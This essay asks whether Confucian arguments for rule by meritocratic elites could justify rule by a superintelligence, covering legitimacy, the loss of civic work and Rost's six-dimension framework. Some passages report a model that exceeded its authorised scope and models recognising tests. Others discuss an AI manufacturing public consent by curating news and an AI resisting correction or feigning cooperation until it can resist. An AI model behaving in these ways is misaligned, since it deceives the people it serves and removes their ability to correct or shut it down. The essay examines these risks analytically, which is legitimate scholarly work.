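In the closing passage of *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy* (*Ethics*, 2021), Angle suggests starting from the *Western Inscription*, in which the eleventh-century neo-Confucian Zhang Zai describes the universe as a single family. People would then think of their relations with everything in it as degrees of kinship, and would be guided by care, attention, reciprocity, mutuality, learning and growth.

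The passage is about the whole cosmos, not machines in particular. Applied to machines, it would replace mastery with a relationship in which each side gives and receives. That makes good sense for a machine that could benefit from care, but it is harder to see what people could give back to a machine with no feelings or interests. Bell found the appeal to Zhang Zai obscure and wondered whether it would lead to different conclusions even about animals.

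Angle sees an important place for humane or harmonious forms of hierarchy, and he partly shares the scholar Aaron Stalnaker's concern that many modern societies treat dependence as a kind of illness. Someone with this view could accept relying on a more capable machine, as long as the people who relied on it kept learning and growing.

### When people defer to a robot's judgement

In *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Qin Zhu of Virginia Tech derives two principles for engineers from the book *Just Hierarchy*. The first is that AI systems should be tools with a lower moral standing than humans. The second is that people should judge those systems by whether they help users meet the obligations of their roles, such as parent, child or teacher. Zhu compares the first principle with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that robots should be "servants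 you own". Bryson worried that treating robots as persons would lead people to treat one another worse and to blame machines for human decisions.

Zhu recognizes that the first principle is hard to follow in practice. A robot that works with autistic children often has to seem human to do its job. The children may then treat it as a person, and their parents may feel less need to supervise the treatment because the robot appears to know more than they do. If the parents think it can't make mistakes, they may let it make decisions about their child's welfare. The robot would still officially be a tool, but it would have some of the parents' authority.

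Zhu's remedy is to make the robot's limits visible, for instance by having it refuse or fail at some tasks, and to demand the user's attention. This should work for a robot that has obvious limits. It would be much harder with a system that was nearly always right, since engineers would have to make it fail on purpose, and the failures would harm patients. Zhu leaves open whether people will value the robot's judgements above those of doctors and nurses.

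Zhu also describes a caregiving robot whose patient refuses to take her medicine. The robot's role is to look after her health, but it should also respect her choices, and the role alone does not settle which comes first. He concludes that robots need more fundamental moral principles for such cases. A robot that always overruled the patient for her own good would resemble Mill's good despot on a small scale.

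Bell and Wang's discussion of self-driving cars shows how machines might shape character while people keep control of the rules. If every owner could choose how considerate her car is, a courteous driver's car would keep giving way to reckless ones until she felt cheated and changed the setting. Bell and Wang would therefore make deference the default in every car, so that courtesy is reciprocal. Drivers would lose a choice, but other humans would set the default, and citizens could ask them to change it.

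### Whether an AI could lead by example

Confucian philosophers have published very little on whether AI should govern, and none of the writers discussed here proposes rule by a superintelligence. Bell's 2026 essay covers cars, carers and teachers but not officials. He thinks an AI cannot replace a human teacher, because a good teacher wins the student's trust, sets an example, and shares rituals such as eating and singing together after class. He would accept an AI teacher only where no human was available. Confucius expected rulers to lead by example too, so Bell has a reason to doubt that an AI could replace them, although he does not draw this conclusion.

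TechNode's popular essay *Confucius in Shenzhen* (2019) imagines Confucius listening to someone who thinks good government is only a matter of accuracy. Confucius objects that policies rest on moral judgements, such as whether the state should support the poor, and that ordinary people become benevolent by watching virtuous people judge. He adds that AI could never grasp human emotion, however much data it processed. That last claim is a prediction about technology and may turn out to be false. The point about example is stronger. People admire an official who turns down a bribe that would have paid for his son's wedding because he gave something up, which a machine that has no desires cannot do, even if it is perfectly honest.

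Some Confucian philosophers ask whether engineers could build an artificial *junzi*, a system that shows virtue in its relationships, fulfils its roles and keeps learning. Such a system would not necessarily rule, since a *junzi* can advise or teach without holding office. In an article on technocracy, Zhu and a co-author argue that virtue is crucial to selecting technical experts and legitimising their political power. If AI systems had to meet the same standard, making correct decisions about the water supply would not be enough to qualify them for political power.

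### The sage-king tradition and Chinese attitudes to AI

Other writers claim that Confucian culture makes China receptive to powerful AI. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, argue that the sage-king tradition shapes how the Chinese public sees technological progress and helps legitimise strong state leadership. They think this helps explain the speed of China's AI programme, which they see as aimed more at national self-realisation than at global dominance.

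In this account the state acts as the sage-king and AI is one of its projects, so the argument does not support having an AI ruler. Liu and Tan divide Chinese technology policy since 1949 into a military-industrial period, a market-oriented period from 1978 and a security-minded period from 2012. Confucianism is more than two thousand years old, so it cannot by itself explain why policy changed direction twice in under seventy years. It was also, by Bell's account, marginal in China for much of the twentieth century.

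*China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (Asia Times, 2025) presents China's Confucian and Daoist heritage as good preparation for steering superintelligence, and again assumes that humans will do the steering. An earlier article for the World Economic Forum (2018) came closer to linking AI with political meritocracy. It predicted that the logic of algorithms would lead to a more meritocratic and communitarian culture, though a culture can become more meritocratic while every official remains human. It also cited Bell on China's institutions as the main alternative to liberal democracy. An essay in Big Think warns that claims of a natural affinity between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

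## Whether the argument supports rule by a superintelligence

Bell and Wang want machines to obey people. But the premises that Confucian meritocrats use to defend human rulers can also support an argument for a superintelligent one, whether or not any of them would accept it:

1. People can live good lives without ruling.
2. What justifies authority is the good it does for the people subject to it.
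3. Nobody has a right to an equal share of political power.
4. A superintelligence would do people more good than any human government could.
5. A superintelligence should therefore rule.

Bell, Chan and Bai all deny that citizens have a basic right to equal power, and the claim about what justifies authority is Chan's service conception. None of them makes the claim about how well a superintelligence would serve, which is a prediction about a machine that nobody has built. But the prediction is worth granting for the sake of argument, as Mill granted his opponents a perfect despot.

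The claim that people can live well without ruling removes one objection to rule by a superintelligence, that a ruler who kept all the governing to itself would spoil everyone else's life. But it doesn't show that any particular ruler has a right to rule, and it would fit a hereditary king or a military junta equally well. Denying equal political rights doesn't establish a right to rule either, because if nobody has a natural right to power, a superintelligence doesn't have one.

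The case therefore rests on service. But Chan requires only sufficient virtue and ability, so an adequate human government could stay in office. The conclusion requires the stronger principle that power should go to whoever would serve best. The difference between the two principles shrinks as the gap in ability grows. If a health ministry lets 20,000 people a year die of a disease that a superintelligence would have prevented, it is hard to call the ministry adequate.

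Serving people also does not always require giving them orders. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically gives someone authority. A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to control his diet. A superintelligence could do much of its good by advising human officials, as Yi Yin advised a king. A defender of superintelligent rule can answer that officials often ignore good advice. But if the advice were so good that officials stopped questioning it, the superintelligence would be ruling anyway.

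### Philosophers on rule by AI

Some philosophers have come close to defending AI rule, usually with reservations. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, observes that AI already outperforms people at some problems that require strategic reasoning and the analysis of vast amounts of data, and argues that few human activities fit that description better than politics. This supports the premise about ability, at least for some decisions. An AI might work out how a petrol tax would affect ten million households, but more data would not settle whether people in remote villages should pay more so that people in cities can breathe cleaner air.

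Alexander Guerrero defended lottocracy, a system that picks policymakers from the citizens by lottery, on the grounds that it might respond better to public opinion and govern better than the present system. In *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater argues that if those are the aims, sophisticated AI might achieve them better still, so Guerrero's assumptions could also justify letting AI make policy. Bell faces the same difficulty, because his four complaints about elections are all about results. If he prefers examinations to elections because they produce better government, he needs some further reason not to prefer a machine that produces even better government.

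*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. Some familiar objections clearly lose force. Mill, for example, feared that educated voters would pass laws in the interest of their own class. An AI belongs to no class, although the company that built it may have interests of its own. However, the article then raises an objection to every form of epistocracy, including AI rule, based on what a whole people can achieve.

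### From some people to everyone

The claim that people can live well without ruling may cover a few people or everyone, and it may or may not assume that other humans are governing:

1. Some people flourish without ruling.
2. Any given person can flourish without ruling.
3. Everyone outside government can flourish while other humans govern.
4. Everyone can flourish when no human governs.

Yan Hui and Amy, the pet groomer in Brennan's example, show that some people flourish without ruling. It is less clear that any given person could, since Bob, the state senator in the same example, has built his life around politics. Even if any given person could, it would not follow that everyone could at once. Any one villager can give up farming, but if they all do, the village starves. It is still plausible that everyone outside government can flourish while other humans govern, because in Mencius's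 division of labour some people still do the work that the rest give up.

The case for a superintelligent ruler that left people no public role would depend on the last claim, that everyone can flourish when no human governs. All the available evidence comes from people who lived under human governments, so it cannot directly show whether that claim is true.

Mencius offers a good argument for accepting rule by a superintelligence. Yu could have gone home to his family if a machine had drained the flood. If the able have a duty to serve for the sake of others, that duty ends when others no longer need them, and losing their role only relieves them of a burden.

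The step fails if people outside government get something from human government besides good policy. A potter whose son is studying for the examinations can hope that his son will become an official, and a machine's good decisions could not replace that hope. The potter also benefits from living among people who have governed, such as a retired magistrate who can tell him whether the new magistrate's excuses are reasonable. After two generations of rule by a superintelligence, nobody would have experience of governing.

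He may also share in what his people do together. According to *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country's citizens argue about slavery for thirty years and finally vote to abolish it. They can be proud of that. If a superintelligence had abolished it for them at the start, the slaves would have been free thirty years sooner, but abolition would not have been the citizens' achievement.

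The example shows how much such an achievement can harm other people. The loss also falls on the people as a whole, so a further argument would be needed to show that it makes any one citizen's life worse. The objection applies to every epistocracy, so a Confucian meritocrat can't easily use it only against machines. He could reply that human officials belong to the people, so their achievements are partly the people's own.

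The step matters most to people with a talent for politics. Lin, the retired schoolteacher, might notice little change in her day, but Confucius would lose a great deal. Each time a ruler refused to employ him, he could hope that the next would be wiser, but under a superintelligence that needed no ministers, he would have had no other ruler to approach.

### Virtue, and how anyone could check it

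Confucians require rulers to be good as well as able. If humaneness involves feeling for others, a machine without feelings cannot have it, though it might still reliably act as a humane person would. That could be enough for people who mainly want a ruler to treat them well.

In a passage that Chan uses and Chiu quotes, Xunzi writes that "there is no model that will produce order," because methods of government need a *junzi* to apply them. This counts against a program that awards pensions by a fixed formula, but a superintelligence would by definition be good at judging new cases, which makes it more like Xunzi's *junzi* than like his model.

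Chiu adds that officials develop and show traits such as trustworthiness only through repeated practice in new situations, and that they can easily lose their virtue. One examination would therefore not be enough. Bell's model relies on long careers, during which colleagues see how an official behaves. A superintelligence could have a long record too, but a good record in minor posts would only show how it behaves while people can still switch it off. An ambitious official may also stay honest only until he reaches the top, but his colleagues have felt similar temptations, and he will still need their help when he gets there.

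Developers already struggle to establish how far they can trust systems much weaker than a superintelligence. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

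If a candidate can tell when its examiners are watching, its good behaviour under examination is weak evidence that it is virtuous. The examiners would have to study its internal workings instead. Rost notes that researchers can now pick out individual features inside large AI models, but this does not yet explain the models' decisions. People might therefore be unable to tell whether a superintelligence is virtuous or only behaves as if it were.

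### Willing acceptance and moral example

Chan's condition that the governed accept their ruler freely might be easy to meet at first. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40% among Americans, 31% among Britons and over 75% among Chinese respondents. But support for replacing some politicians does not show support for rule by a superintelligence, and people who are tired of their politicians may welcome almost any alternative.

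Acceptance would be harder to interpret once the superintelligence was in power. A system that understood people very well could manufacture acceptance, for instance by choosing what news each person saw. It might do so with good intentions, to keep the country calm. To find out whether people accepted it freely, researchers would need to check that people had heard from critics the system had not selected and could choose another government. After fifty years, few people would remember any other government, and free acceptance would be hard to tell from habit.

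On Chan's reading, the early Confucians also valued the bond between a people and its ruler for its own sake. If the superintelligence had no feelings, only the people would feel affection, as with the old man and his robot in Bell and Wang's example.

Confucians expect rulers to improve people by setting an example. A machine could be patient with a rude petitioner or admit a mistake in public, and people could copy it. They wouldn't have to meet it in person, just as later Confucians followed the example of sage emperors they knew only from stories. But much of the power of those stories comes from what the sages gave up to act well, as Yu gave up his home life. A machine has no home life to give up, so although it can show people the right thing to do, it can't show them that someone like themselves could bear to do it.

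Researchers could fairly easily study whether a superintelligence improved people's conduct. They could check whether people filled in their tax returns more honestly, or handed in more lost purses, after it took over from human officials. They would have to rule out that people behaved better only because a machine was watching them.

### Criticism, removal and open offices

A superintelligence could listen to criticism better than any king. It could read every letter on the day it arrived, no matter who wrote it, and it need not be vain.

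It is less clear what critics' letters could tell a superintelligent ruler. A minister who remonstrated with a king often knew something the king did not. If the ruler knew more than its critics about almost everything, most of them would eventually assume they were mistaken and stop writing. They could still tell it what they wanted. People in a town with money for either a bridge or a park may not know which they prefer until they have argued about it, so even an all-seeing ruler could not learn their preference beforehand.

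Counting how often the system changed its decisions would not prove that it was open to criticism, because it could plan small concessions in advance. A better test would be to let a panel of citizens block a decision and then publish how the system responded.

Removal is more difficult. Engineers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost considers how a superintelligence might be corrigible. It might sincerely value accepting limits, but then people would again be relying on its virtue. Its designers might build limits that no amount of intelligence could get around, but nobody has demonstrated such limits for a system that capable. It might be too weak to escape, but then it would not really be a superintelligence. Rost leaves open the possibility that it might accept limits after reasoning that it could govern more effectively if people trusted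 it.

Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have faced consequences for refusing. All of these safeguards would be weaker against a superintelligence.

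People must also be able to govern themselves after they remove it. A country could test this by suspending the system for a month every year and giving its work to human officials. If the system resisted or the officials could not cope, people would find out while they could still respond. The test would not detect a system that cooperated every year while waiting for a better opportunity to resist.

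Since no human could win a post on merit against a superintelligence, offices would stay open to human talent only if a government reserved some of them for people. A political meritocrat who supported this would need a reason to choose the less able candidate. He might say that governing is good for the people who do it, but he would then be conceding a point that Mill and some Confucian democrats make against him. He would concede less if he appealed to safety, on the grounds that people who had never governed could not take over if the superintelligence failed.

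It would be fairly easy to check whether the officials in the reserved posts actually governed. If they never departed from the machine's advice, they would only be carrying out its decisions.

### Mill's despot, and the loss of work and care

Mill objected to what happens to everyone else when one ruler does all the thinking about common affairs. A superintelligence's greater ability does not answer this objection, because Mill had already granted his despot as much ability as the job required.

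A superintelligence might stunt people more than Mill's despot could. Mill expected families under a despot to keep some practical sense because they would still run their own lives, and he assumed nobody else could do this for them. A superintelligence could, and it might teach the children, run the shop, nurse the sick and sit with the old.

This would damage the Confucian argument even more, because the argument depends on people developing their judgement and sympathy at home, at work and in ritual. If a machine walks to market beside the stubborn old father and catches him whenever he stumbles, his son no longer has to weigh the father's pride against his safety. Lin would not have learned fairness from teaching her forty pupils if a machine had taught them one at a time.

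Care would probably survive better than work. An old man may want his son's company as well as help walking, and no machine can be his son. But someone who buys a pot may only want the best pot. The potter could still make pots for pleasure, as people still play chess even though computers are better at it. But no household would need his pots, and much of what work teaches people comes from knowing that others depend on them.

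A superintelligence could do all this without ruling. Companies could sell the same machines under a human government, while a superintelligent ruler might keep them out of classrooms and sickrooms because it understood what people would lose. Under such a ruler, people would keep their private responsibilities only as long as it allowed, just as the subjects of Mill's despot keep their liberties. A meritocrat who says people can live well without power over their government would have to explain how they could then be sure of keeping the parts of life he says they need.

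### Rost's six dimensions

Rost published a framework in April 2026 for judging any plan to give an artificial system a role in government. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that the minds of those who govern and those they govern are roughly equal. Without it, he argues, several basic safeguards fail.

Rost applies the framework to a limited kind of rule. A single superintelligence has a task defined by the constitution, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that countries keep to their treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He compares it with existing institutions on six dimensions:

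| Dimension | What it asks | Existing comparison | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to govern? | An algorithm that advised judges on sentencing | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and impose penalties? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
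| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

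Rost finds four structural failures, by which he means failures that come from the gap in ability itself and so would affect any version of the plan. His most useful observation is that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether prices are rising and replace its head. But if a superintelligence closed a major port, parliament might be unable to follow its reasons or to tell whether the closure had helped, and so would not know whether to penalise it.

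Rost's framework is one author's analysis, not an established test, and he declares that he directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI. The framework's dimensions come largely from democratic and republican theory, and he considers the objection that this made a negative result inevitable. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing well on accountability. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that it is fair to a superintelligence. If a legitimate ruler must give reasons that citizens can follow, a ruler whose thinking goes beyond theirs fails more or less by definition.

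Chan could reject that standard, since he does not base authority on reasons that every citizen can follow. But the service conception has a related problem. In Raz's version, as Rost explains it, people must be able to judge an authority's record, even if they do not understand its reasoning. A superintelligence might change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the figures by which people judged it. If it announced that hospital deaths had halved, citizens might have to trust both its way of counting deaths and its estimate of how many people would otherwise have died.

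Rost may also be too confident that a superintelligence's reasoning would be beyond human understanding. He says a system limited to reasoning people could follow would lose its advantage over them. But finding an answer is often much harder than checking it, as when a student follows a proof she would never have discovered. Rost himself accepts that if people lack only the tools to see how the system reasons, engineers may be able to solve the problem.

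Philosophers also disagree about how much it matters if people cannot see how a decision was made. Danaher's *The threat of algocracy* argues that government by algorithm significantly threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov 2025) takes Danaher to base this on the opacity of the algorithms, and replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For example, a pensioner who can't understand the formula for her pension has a serious complaint if this keeps her from appealing against a mistake.

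Rost says little about whether people would live well under such a system. He mentions that his framework may leave out effects on human agency and the possibility that democratic participation is good in itself. So a superintelligence could pass all six of his tests and its rule could still be open to Mill's objection.

### A limited ruler that people can dismiss

The kind of limited rule Rost describes is also the hardest case for people who think superintelligent rule would make lives worse. Suppose a superintelligence manages a country's rivers, epidemics and treaties. Elected town and provincial governments do everything else and recruit their officials by examination. The country votes every ten years on whether to keep the system, and a majority of the provinces can suspend it at any time.

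Lin would have more political power in this country than in Bell's model. She could still vote for her village head and petition the education office, but could also help dismiss the country's ruler. Anyone who thinks she can live well under Bell's leaders would find it hard to say that she lacks something here because she has too little power.

Mill's objections would also lose much of their force. These citizens would have the voice in national affairs and the occasional public duties that he asked for. The ruler would hold its power only as long as they allowed it, and their own share of power would not depend on its permission. Angle's demand for a real public role could also be met, as long as the law protected the towns and provinces.

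If a superintelligence ruled, no human could ever hold the highest office, which would be a real loss to someone like Bob. But Confucian scholars had no prospect of the throne under an established dynasty either, and they still thought a man could live admirably as a minister or a teacher.

Opponents can argue that the arrangement would not last, and Rost describes several ways its limits might fail. Legislatures pleased with the system could lawfully vote to give it one new task after another. In an emergency it might exceed its mandate, and people would be inclined to forgive it if it succeeded. The limits would also be hard to draw, since anything that manages rivers affects farming, and farming affects the price of food. Rost suggests strict constitutional limits, advance plans for emergencies, and independent judges to settle disputes about the limits. All of these would require people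 to turn down help they had good reason to think would work.

Even if the limits held, people might lose the ability to govern without the superintelligence. A province that had not managed its own floods for forty years would have few engineers who knew how. If the yearly suspension became so dangerous that nobody would carry it out, people would keep the legal right to dismiss their ruler but could no longer use it.

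These objections are about risk and would not apply if the arrangement stayed as its designers intended. An opponent who thinks people would still live worse lives in that case has to argue that humans should make their most important common decisions themselves, even though a machine would decide better. The vote every ten years makes this harder to argue, because people would be choosing who decides. Most voters in a democracy do no more than that in national politics, and few democrats think this spoils the voters' lives.
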